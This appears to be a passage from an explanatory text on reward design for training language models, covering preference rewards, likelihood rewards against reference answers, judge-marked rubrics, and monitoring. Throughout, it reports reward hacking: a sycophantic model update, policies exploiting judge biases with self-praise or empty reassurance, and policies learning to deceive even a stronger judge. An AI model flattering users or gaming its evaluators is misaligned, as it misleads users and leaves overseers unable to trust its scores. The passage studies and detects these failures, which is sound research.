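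In a post-mortem a few days later, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The usual automated evaluations had looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Several changes shipped together, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. But it is consistent with the problem with thumbs-up data, which record how a reply felt at the time. A reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would still reward flattery wherever users liked it.

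Because it feared reward hacking, DeepSeek used preference rewards only late in the second reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*. It trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of replies, with preferences from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than from people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the order shuffled. The researchers averaged the judgments, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected replies so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones.

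That second stage raised scores on two benchmarks where language models judge open-ended replies, from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard. The 2024 AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%, since earlier stages had already trained reasoning heavily. The Arena-Hard gain is weaker evidence than it looks because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs using Arena-Hard's own prompt format, so the policy was partly learning to score well with that kind of judge. DeepSeek's researchers list writing among the tasks for which a dependable reward is hard to build, and describe scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open problem.

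### A judge that compares two texts

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, tried to make a preference reward for creative writing that is harder to exploit. A Bradley–Terry reward model reads one text and returns a number. Their judge reads two texts, writes down the principles that matter for this particular request, criticises both texts and then gives each a score from 0 to 10. They built it from Qwen3-32B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, in three steps:

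1. They started with about 30,000 recorded preferences between pieces of writing and kept the 10,000 or so clearest.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, critiqued 1,000 of these pairs in both orders. Its verdict matched the recorded preference both ways in only 500 pairs, and those critiques became the examples for fine-tuning.
3. They trained the judge further with GRPO. It earned +1 for giving the preferred text the higher score and −1 for the reverse, with a smaller reward when the winning margin was under two points.

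The third step is ordinary RLVR with the recorded preferences as the answer key. A program can check whether the judge agrees with the choice someone made, but not whether that choice was good.

Next, Jia and colleagues used the judge to train a writing policy. For each request, the policy wrote a group of texts, 16 in their example, and the algorithm picked one at random as a temporary reference. Every text that beat the reference got an advantage of +1, and the rest got −1. If the reference is the fifth best of 16, four texts get +1 and twelve get −1. If it is the third best, the split is 2 to 14, and the algorithm drops the request because such an uneven split provides little training signal. The reference comes from the policy's current output, so the standard rises as the policy improves.

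As a baseline, Jia and colleagues trained the same starting model with GRPO and a conventional reward model. Some of the baseline's replies turned into gibberish early in training, but it still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark, compared with 8.29 for Writing-Zero and 6.89 for the starting model. On an in-house test, Writing-Zero scored highest at 3.84, compared with 2.83 for the baseline and 1.23 for the starting model. The in-house scores come from a separate reward model, which they say agrees well with human ratings.

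The baseline also learned to explain how well its text met the request. These explanations made up about 22% of its output, compared with 4% for Writing-Zero.

Human readers found smaller gains when they compared models' replies to 166 requests. Jia and colleagues trained one of these models, Writing-R1, in the same way, starting from a fine-tuned model. Writing-R1 beat the fine-tuned model 47 times, lost 13 times and tied 106 times. Against a version trained with the conventional reward model, it won 28 times, lost 18 and tied 120, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

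The judge isn't very accurate. On two sets of writing preferences, it picked the preferred text 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The conventional reward model, trained on far more data, picked it 64.7% and 62.8% of the time. Yet training with the less accurate judge produced the better policy on the in-house test. Accuracy on existing rollouts was also a poor guide to how well maths checkers worked in training. The experiment doesn't show why the judge worked better, because Jia and colleagues changed the reward and the training algorithm at the same time.

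### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

Many questions have a good answer in a textbook or on a web forum, but no reliable program for comparing other answers with it. One way to use such an answer as a reward is to measure the probability the policy assigns to it after reasoning about the question.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriFree, which uses the policy's probability of the reference answer directly as the reward for its reasoning. The policy writes its reasoning $z$ for a question $x$ and stops where its answer would begin. The training program then inserts the reference answer $y^\star$ and computes the probability that the policy would have written it, $\pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z)$.

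To see why this is close to RLVR, suppose that only the exact string "77" counts as right and that, after a certain piece of reasoning, the policy would answer "77" 60% of the time. Ordinary RLVR samples one answer and pays 1 or 0, which averages 0.6. VeriFree pays 0.6 every time. In general, the expected exact-match reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x,z)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y = y^\star\}\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}\{y=y^\star\} = \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x,z),$$

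because every term in the sum except the one for $y^\star$ is zero. The two methods therefore push the policy in the same direction on average. VeriFree's updates are less noisy, because it removes the luck of which answer the policy happens to sample.

The update has two parts. The first makes a piece of reasoning more likely if the reference answer is more probable after it than after the other attempts at the same question. The second trains the policy to write the reference answer after the reasoning, weighted by that answer's probability, so it has little effect when the reasoning points to a different answer.

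Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects and compared VeriFree with using a separate language model as a checker. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the checker. On the harder SuperGPQA, it rose from 31.0% to 38.0% with VeriFree and to 37.1% with the checker. The smallest model scored practically the same with both methods (46.9% and 47.0% on MMLU-Pro). VeriFree also uses less memory because it doesn't need a second model. A version trained without maths questions still improved at maths.

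These are good results for questions with short, definite answers. For the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues kept only reference answers of fewer than seven tokens, and the exams were multiple choice. A further run on data that included longer answers did about as well on the same exams. The experiments didn't test whether VeriFree could teach a policy to write a better explanation.

### Long reference answers

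The probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks very quickly with length. Suppose better reasoning raises the average (geometric mean) probability per token from 0.80 to 0.85:

| Reference answer | Per-token probability | Probability of the whole answer | Its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 0.80 | 0.26 | −1.3 |
| 6 tokens | 0.85 | 0.38 | −1.0 |
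| 200 tokens | 0.80 | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | −44.6 |
| 200 tokens | 0.85 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | −32.5 |

For the short answer, VeriFree's reward rises from 0.26 to 0.38, a large enough difference to learn from. For the long answer, both rewards are practically zero and so is the update, but the logarithms of the rewards still differ clearly between the two pieces of reasoning.

JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization) uses the logarithm. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, begin with the quantity they would like to raise, which is the log-probability of the reference answer $a^*$ averaged over all the reasoning $c$ that the policy might write. They can't estimate its gradient from samples without bias, because the average sits inside the logarithm. Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound that they can use:

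$$\log \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x,c)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x,c)\big].$$

If two equally likely pieces of reasoning give the reference answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, the left side is $\log 0.255 \approx -1.37$ and the right side is about −2.65. The gap matters because one hopeless attempt lowers the bound sharply even when another attempt works well. JEPO narrows the gap by sampling several pieces of reasoning and averaging their probabilities before taking the logarithm. The bound gets closer to the true value as the number of samples grows, and Tang and colleagues mostly used four.

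JEPO's update also has two parts. One uses the log-probability as the reward for the reasoning, and the other is a supervised part that trains the policy to write the reference answer whatever the reasoning was. VeriFree scales down the supervised part when the reasoning is poor.

On MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers, JEPO matched RLVR on held-out problems. Tang and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Numina, a maths collection in which the automatic checker couldn't check at least 40% of the answers. RLVR improved somewhat faster when only that checker graded the answers. When a language model also graded the answers the checker rejected, JEPO did slightly better, especially on the problems the checker couldn't check. Using RLVR on problems where at least one attempt passed and JEPO on the rest worked best.

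On the third dataset, which consisted entirely of proofs, JEPO gave unseen reference proofs a higher likelihood than supervised fine-tuning did, with both 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. Tang and colleagues didn't grade the proofs that the trained policies wrote, because they considered grading them too unreliable even for leading models. A policy can become better at predicting a textbook's proof without becoming better at proving things. Conversely, RLVR had raised accuracy on Numina without improving the likelihood of the reference answers.

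Later comparisons are less favourable to JEPO. When Zhou and colleagues trained it on their web questions, the reasoning shrank to almost nothing and the policy did worse than the base model. They attribute this to noisy data and the supervised part of the update. If the reasoning ends with 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, JEPO still trains the policy to answer 6, so the policy learns to ignore its own reasoning. JEPO worked on cleaner maths data, scoring 83.0% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 83.8% for RLVR and 84.6% for VeriFree.

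Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, ran the broadest comparison, on two maths datasets with checkable answers and two with long answers. VeriFree made no progress on the long answers, as the table above suggests. A plain log-probability reward worked on all four datasets, and on the checkable ones it matched or beat ordinary RLVR. But on long answers it only matched supervised fine-tuning, which trains the policy to produce the answer without reasoning. The reasoning became very short early in training and stayed short, and measures that kept it longer hurt performance.

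This seems to conflict with JEPO's advantage over fine-tuning on proofs. Both studies took their proofs from Numina but trained different models, which may explain part of the difference. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' results suggest that, for long answers, training with the reward has so far been a more complicated way to imitate the reference answers.

### Good answers that differ from the reference

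The equality behind VeriFree holds only if exactly one string counts as correct. If the reference is "8/5", a policy that would answer "1.6" with near certainty receives almost no reward. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to the references for a set of maths problems, results improved only slightly. A policy can soon learn the usual format of a short answer, but it has no similar way to predict which of many good explanations the reference contains.

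In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) consider the question of whether quantum physics is deterministic, with the reference answer "No". An exact-match checker gives no reward to "Quantum physics is not deterministic", though it means the same thing. They instead reward an answer according to how likely the reference is to follow from the same reasoning. To score a policy's answer $a$, they sample several pieces of reasoning and average the probability of the reference after each, giving more weight to reasoning that makes $a$ likely. Reasoning that leads to the full sentence would usually lead to "No" as well, so the sentence earns part of the reward.

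With general-domain training data, this reward gave a higher average score than exact match, VeriFree or a trained checker model. It also gives some credit to near misses. In one maths problem whose answer was 14, the right answer received 0.752, the wrong answer 13 received 0.313, and 94 received almost nothing. Xiao and colleagues present this as useful partial credit, which it may be if someone who reaches 13 has mostly reasoned well. But the reward reflects only which answers the policy tends to confuse, so a policy that often mixes up two opposite answers would give each of them credit when the other is correct.

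For open-ended writing, *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) uses a language model to extract points of content and features of style from a reference reply, then checks the policy's reply for them with fixed rules. This allows more varied wording than matching the whole answer, and it needs no reward model during training. But it still treats one writer's choices as the standard. If the reference explains opportunity cost through a student's lost wages, the extracted points may mention wages, and a clear explanation that uses a farmer's choice of crops would not match them.

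All these methods need someone to have written a good answer first, and VeriFree and JEPO rely on it more than the others do. They replace the policy's own answer with the reference, so the explanation the policy would have given never receives a score. A preference model scores that explanation and can rank it above the reference if it is better.

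## Rubrics marked by a judge model

A preference model can score one explanation of opportunity cost above another without giving any reason. A rubric puts the reasons in writing. It lists the criteria for one task, each with a weight, and a judge model marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the share of the total weight that the reply earns:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

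where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a reply explains opportunity cost using the example of a student who gives up a year's wages to study. It defines the idea well and adds that the cost is real even though the student pays nobody. But it doesn't state the amount of the wages.

| Criterion | Weight | Correct mark | Judge's mark |
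|---|---|---|---|
| Defines the cost of a choice as the value of the best alternative given up | 5 | met | met |
| Works through an example with numbers | 3 | not met | met |
| Explains that the cost is real even if no money changes hands | 2 | met | met |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The reply should score (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7, but the reward is 1.0 because the judge wrongly credited the second criterion, perhaps because a story about wages looks like an example with numbers.

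This mistake can do more damage than a difference of 0.3 suggests. Suppose eight rollouts all deserve 0.7 and the judge overrates one of them. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes their scale, so the overrated reply gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer among eight attempts at a maths problem.

### Writing the criteria

Experts can write rubrics by hand, as physicians did for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. But training sets contain tens of thousands of prompts, so developers usually have a language model write the rubrics.

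*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. A language model read each prompt with a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. It labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrased pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that avoiding one adds to the score.

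OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, then graded 16 rollouts per prompt. In one version, it marked each criterion and a program added up the weights. In another, it gave a single score from 1 to 10 based on the whole rubric. The single score worked better overall, and the researchers didn't have to choose weights, but it makes a reward harder to trace to a particular criterion.

The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than the same model trained on a judge's 1–10 score without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%. Using one list of general criteria, such as conciseness, for every prompt worked less well than using rubrics written for each prompt.

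A smaller experiment helps to explain the gains. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the reply | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

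Giving the judge a reference answer accounts for most of the improvement. Turning that answer into a rubric adds about four points.

Model-written rubrics did as well as human ones here, but they don't always. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, describes a study of 1,147 difficult comparisons in which human rubrics improved judges' accuracy by 27% on average over model-written ones. In another study, carelessly generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on a test of judging to 42.9%, from 55.6% with no rubric.

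The HealthBench gains also call for caution because GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. A policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have scored well on the benchmark too. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more trustworthy because that benchmark has an answer key.

Gunjal and colleagues argue that RLVR is a special case of their method. A checkable reward is a rubric with one criterion of weight 1, where $c_1$ is 1 if the answer matches the key. The algebra is right, and it is useful because one rubric can combine criteria that a program checks with others that a judge marks. But the reward in RLVR is hard to game because a program computes $c_1$. When a judge model computes it, the reward is again a learned proxy, although each criterion is narrower than the overall quality of the reply.

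### Wrong marks and missing criteria

A judge can credit a criterion that the reply doesn't meet, as with the student's wages. A rubric can also omit something important, and then even a perfect judge gives the wrong reward. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reply that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The reply gets full marks because the rubric asks only about the capital.

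Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two faults separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, in one run and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, in another, and kept all other settings the same.

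A reference panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same replies against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Run | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | Wrongly credited share of new gains | Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric (7-point scale) |
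|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92% | 15–21% throughout | −0.95 |
| Science, weak judge | 76% | rose from 63% to 75% | −1.65 |
| Science, strong judge | 92% | 19–28% throughout | −0.31 |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit went to criteria that the whole panel considered unmet. This share also rose for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, starting near 39% and climbing by about 25 points. With the strong judge, it didn't rise.

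Random mistakes by the judge, rather than more exploitation, may explain part of the rise under the weak judge. Once a policy runs out of real improvements, those mistakes make up more of its new credit. But the policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench. Its score peaked at 0.293 after 200 updates, and by update 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end and reached 0.316.

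Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the reply included only some of them. In 35%, the judge treated something as stated when it wasn't, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both.

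Judges also reward replies with little substance. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", where a judge gives high marks to general safety advice or reassurance that contains none of the required content. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge gave high scores to replies that simply claimed to be correct.

To look for criteria missing from the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the model it started from. Panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Training had raised the replies' scores for completeness by 1.07 points on the seven-point scale, but lowered them by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

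The likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward a reply for what it contains. In a sample of almost 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% was for avoiding something or being verifiably correct. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) quotes one presence criterion: "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy". A policy can satisfy many such criteria by adding statements, and it loses little if some of them are wrong. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Replies grew longer and contained more false claims.

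Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Still, these figures are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and didn't test whether a rubric with more penalties would prevent the decline. The judges that preferred the original model were also language models, which share some blind spots. But such judges usually favour long replies, so a bias towards length can't explain why they preferred the shorter ones here.

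This second fault was hard to detect from HealthBench scores, which improved steadily in the strong-judge run even though the panel, judging without a rubric, preferred the original model. HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, with 76% of its weight on things a reply should contain. The HealthBench gains in *Rubrics as Rewards* could therefore hide a similar loss of quality, which nobody would see without also comparing whole replies.

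### Dropping criteria at random

A rubric usually stays the same throughout training, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward every time. The trick is more valuable if the criterion appears in many rubrics. For example, a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can meet a "well-organized" criterion on thousands of prompts.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, followed this process with two judges. GPT-4o mini supplied the training reward. Every 20 updates, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the policy's replies to a separate set of test prompts. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much per token, which is too expensive to mark every rollout.

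In the medical run with Qwen3-8B, both judges' scores on HealthBench-Hard rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near update 240 and had fallen by update 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and fall with learned reward models. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell further, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%, and the late replies all ran to the length limit, filled with repeated headings and placeholder lists.

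The gap between the two scores could arise because one judge is stricter than the other, so Yang and colleagues don't interpret its size. But a fixed difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises.

The remedy is to leave a random 30–50% of the criteria out of the reward at each update, keeping at least three. The same criteria apply to all rollouts for a prompt, so their rewards remain comparable. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

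Suppose one reply leads its group because of a single criterion worth 6 points, and another leads by the same amount because of six criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 3 points. But the first is 6 points half the time and zero otherwise, a standard deviation of 3, while the second has a standard deviation of only about 1.2. In general, with drop probability $f$, the variance of a reply's lead is

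$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2,$$

where $\delta_k$ is how far the reply's mark on criterion $k$ lies above or below the group's average. A trick that depends on one criterion therefore gets a noisier reward than a reply that is better in many ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism. The average reward for the trick relative to everything else hasn't changed, so dropout should slow exploitation more than it prevents it.

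The results fit that expectation. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: average, updates 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, updates 400–600 | Science: fall from peak by update 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% | 21.5 points |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 18.0 points |
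| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 16.4 points |

Dropping half the criteria raised the late science score by 7 points but removed only about a quarter of the decline. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a far better policy than the dropout run produced by update 600. Finding that peak requires regular checks with a stronger judge, so dropout is most useful when such checks are rare. Dropout kept its advantage when Yang and colleagues extended training to two passes through the data.

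The medical gain is only 2 points and comes from one run per setting. With the smallest policy, dropping half the medical criteria brought no gain. Dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric was left. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which rollouts differed most also did worse than the ordinary rubric. The extra weight may have strengthened the reward for the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

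Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raises this to 50%. It also further improved the scores given by the stronger judge, in both subjects and at every model size.

### Comparing replies and changing the rubric

Fixed rubrics can also stop distinguishing between replies. Late in one run in *OPD Before RL*, all eight rollouts earned full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric scores provided no training signal for those groups. A judge that compares two replies can still pick the better one when both meet every criterion.

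*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with a rubric that grows during training. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, so the method needs no stronger model. For each active criterion, the judge compares every pair of rollouts, and a rollout's reward is the share of the other rollouts it beats.

Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 updates. The newest gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half. With three active criteria the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If a story beats six of its seven rivals on the newest criterion, three on the first and four on the second, it earns

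$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{6}{7} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{3}{7} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7} \approx 0.68.$$

The interval of 100 updates comes from an experiment that trained on single criteria such as plot coherence. Performance on the trained criterion kept rising for 200 updates, but overall story quality peaked around update 100 and then declined. Adding a criterion at that point redirects training before other aspects of the stories get too much worse.

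Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories. They preferred those from the trained 4-billion-parameter policy to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. This is some of the best evidence that rubric training can improve writing, because people made the final judgement and the training judge was no stronger than the starting model. They didn't compare the new method with ordinary rubric training, however. For that, Motwani and colleagues relied on language models as judges:

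| Training method | Writing: win rate against the starting model | HealthBench: improvement over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, ordinary scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | not reported |
| Growing rubric, ordinary scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Growing rubric, comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Comparisons brought most of the gain in writing, while the growing rubric brought most of the gain on HealthBench. Motwani and colleagues suggest that comparisons add little on HealthBench because a judge can give consistent marks for questions such as whether a reply lists a treatment's side effects. It is harder to give an absolute mark for how clear a plot is. Comparisons may also work better for legal tasks. In a study that Chen and colleagues cite, rubric scores correlated at 0.150 with the true quality ranking, against 0.908 for pairwise judgements.

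Rewarding rollouts by comparing them in pairs has two drawbacks. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size, from 28 for eight rollouts to 120 for sixteen. The average reward in a group is always one half, because every win for one rollout is a loss for another, so developers can't tell from the training reward whether the policy is getting better or worse overall and need a separate test.

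*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the criteria for every comparison. The judge identifies how two replies differ, then writes weighted criteria for those differences and scores each from −2 to 2. To limit the number of comparisons, it compares each rollout with a single reference from the group, as in *Writing-Zero*. Programs separately check requirements such as length and format. Because the criteria depend on the two replies, a policy can't learn them in advance, but it can still learn which replies the judge tends to score highly, since the same model writes and applies all the criteria.

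### Predicting and detecting exploitation

Researchers usually don't know a judge's hidden biases, which makes it hard to tell when a policy begins to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a judge. Each reply received its normal rubric score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it had a chosen feature: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The researchers tracked the normal score separately so they could see when it diverged from the total.

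The researchers tested four biases on two sets of tasks, and the policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. On health questions, it began exploiting the bias toward blessings at update 68, but the bias toward self-praise only at update 460. The biases it found early were those whose features already tended to appear in good replies at the start of training. Ordinary training made these features more common, which gave the policy more chances to earn the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

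The policy also lost some of its ability as it exploited the judge. Its HealthBench score started at 42.8, and rose to 47.4 after training with the unmodified judge but fell to 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. The Arena-Hard score of the policy trained with the bonus fell only from 10.3 to 8.5. In the matching run on instruction-following tasks, the Arena-Hard score rose slightly, even though the policy had become worse at following instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge model also gave higher scores for some of the same tricks.

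In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict exploitation before training. Their judges compare maths answers with a reference answer instead of using rubrics, but some have strange weaknesses, such as accepting a reply that contains only an opening brace. The researchers multiplied how often the starting policy produces such a reply by how often the judge accepts it. If 2% of the 256 rollouts in an update are lone braces and the judge accepts 60% of those, they earn about three rewards per update.

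Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and this product identified the first trick in all 12. The judge's error rate alone identified it in six, and the policy's habits alone in two. Even a trick that always fools the judge does no harm if the policy never tries it.

All 12 runs used hard problems, where a rollout that exploits the judge may be the only one in its group to earn a reward and so gets a large advantage. The more accurate of two related judges was easier to exploit. Its accuracy on ordinary answers was 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the other, but policies exploited it in all three of its runs on hard problems and exploited the other in only one.

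The method works only for tricks that someone has thought to test. Lyu and colleagues also had to fine-tune the policy on examples of the tricks, because the original model produced them in just 19 of 174,760 replies. Without that fine-tuning, no exploitation appeared in 300 updates. Their measure predicts only the first trick, and in several runs another one later became dominant.

Developers can also monitor for exploitation during training. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late rollouts, looks for suspicious patterns and checks them by counting how often they occur. Without access to the separate scores, the best version estimated when exploitation began to within 20 updates of the reference point on average. A simpler monitor that examined each stage separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

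Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled replies, and measured how much less probable those replies were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 updates of the panel's highest score. Under the weak judge, the training reward was still rising at that point, so it didn't indicate that training should stop. But the gap tracks the panel's rubric scores, so it can't measure anything the rubric leaves out.

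### How much a better judge helps

The strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments is the best case for improving judges. It sharply reduced wrong credit, and the share of wrong credit that remained didn't grow. The loss of overall quality was less than half as large in medicine and about a fifth as large in science. If that pattern held in much longer runs, a good judge would largely solve the problem of wrong marks.

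Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give reason to doubt that it would. They treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores as the true measure of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate them. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Policies trained with the judges that scored immediately showed the familiar pattern of training reward rising while GPT-OSS-120B's score fell. Giving those judges rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B didn't fix this.

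When policies were trained with the reasoning judges, the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave them also kept rising, but the researchers read the replies and found that the policies had learned to deceive GPT-OSS-120B as well. The same replies fooled the judge on a public benchmark, which ranked a small 8-billion-parameter policy above much stronger models at creative writing.

GPT-OSS-120B was also the strong judge in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. Its steady error rate there doesn't mean that a policy can't learn to fool it. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 updates and asked for overall scores. Still, their result weakens any study that relies on a stronger model to detect exploitation, including those by Mahmoud and colleagues and by Yang and Guo. A falling score from the stronger judge is good evidence that something has gone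 wrong, but a rising score is weaker evidence that all is well, because the policy may be fooling both judges.

Policies therefore seem to take longer to exploit the mistakes of better judges, perhaps long enough for the judges to be useful, but they may still do so eventually. Better judges also need more compute. Liu and colleagues needed as many GPUs to run the reasoning judges as to train the policy.

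Missing criteria are a separate problem, because a perfect judge would still reward the reply that put Paris in Asia. *Rubric Armor* tries to find such gaps before training. One model writes a bad reply that meets every criterion, another confirms that it is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better of two replies 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. Policies trained on them had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. The average number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. But a flaw stays out of the rubric if the model that checks the bad reply misses it.

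## Whether skill from checkable tasks carries over to other tasks

Developers would need preference models and rubrics much less if training a model only on maths and code also made it better at tasks without a checker, such as explaining opportunity cost. Researchers call this effect transfer, and they measure it by training a model only on tasks that have a checker and testing it on tasks that don't.

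The gain means more when set beside what direct training achieves with a substitute reward, such as a preference model's score:

$$\text{transfer share} = \frac{\text{score after checkable training} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score after direct training} - \text{starting score}}.$$

Suppose a model's explanations win 10% of comparisons at first, 30% after maths training and 50% after preference training. The transfer share is then 20 points out of 40, or one half. If the share were close to 1, substitute rewards would add almost nothing.

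### Four expectations

Dwarkesh Patel describes AI laboratories as betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks will produce a general problem solver, able to work for weeks on an open-ended project despite errors and ambiguity. He calls this an open empirical question and doubts that the bet will fully succeed, because training environments are short and repeatable, unlike building a business. He offers only thin evidence, a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may do worse on longer inputs than they were trained on, and Patel admits he may be reading too much into it. Patel expects verifiable-reward training to produce agents competent enough to start real work, but they would need new ways of learning on the job to keep improving.

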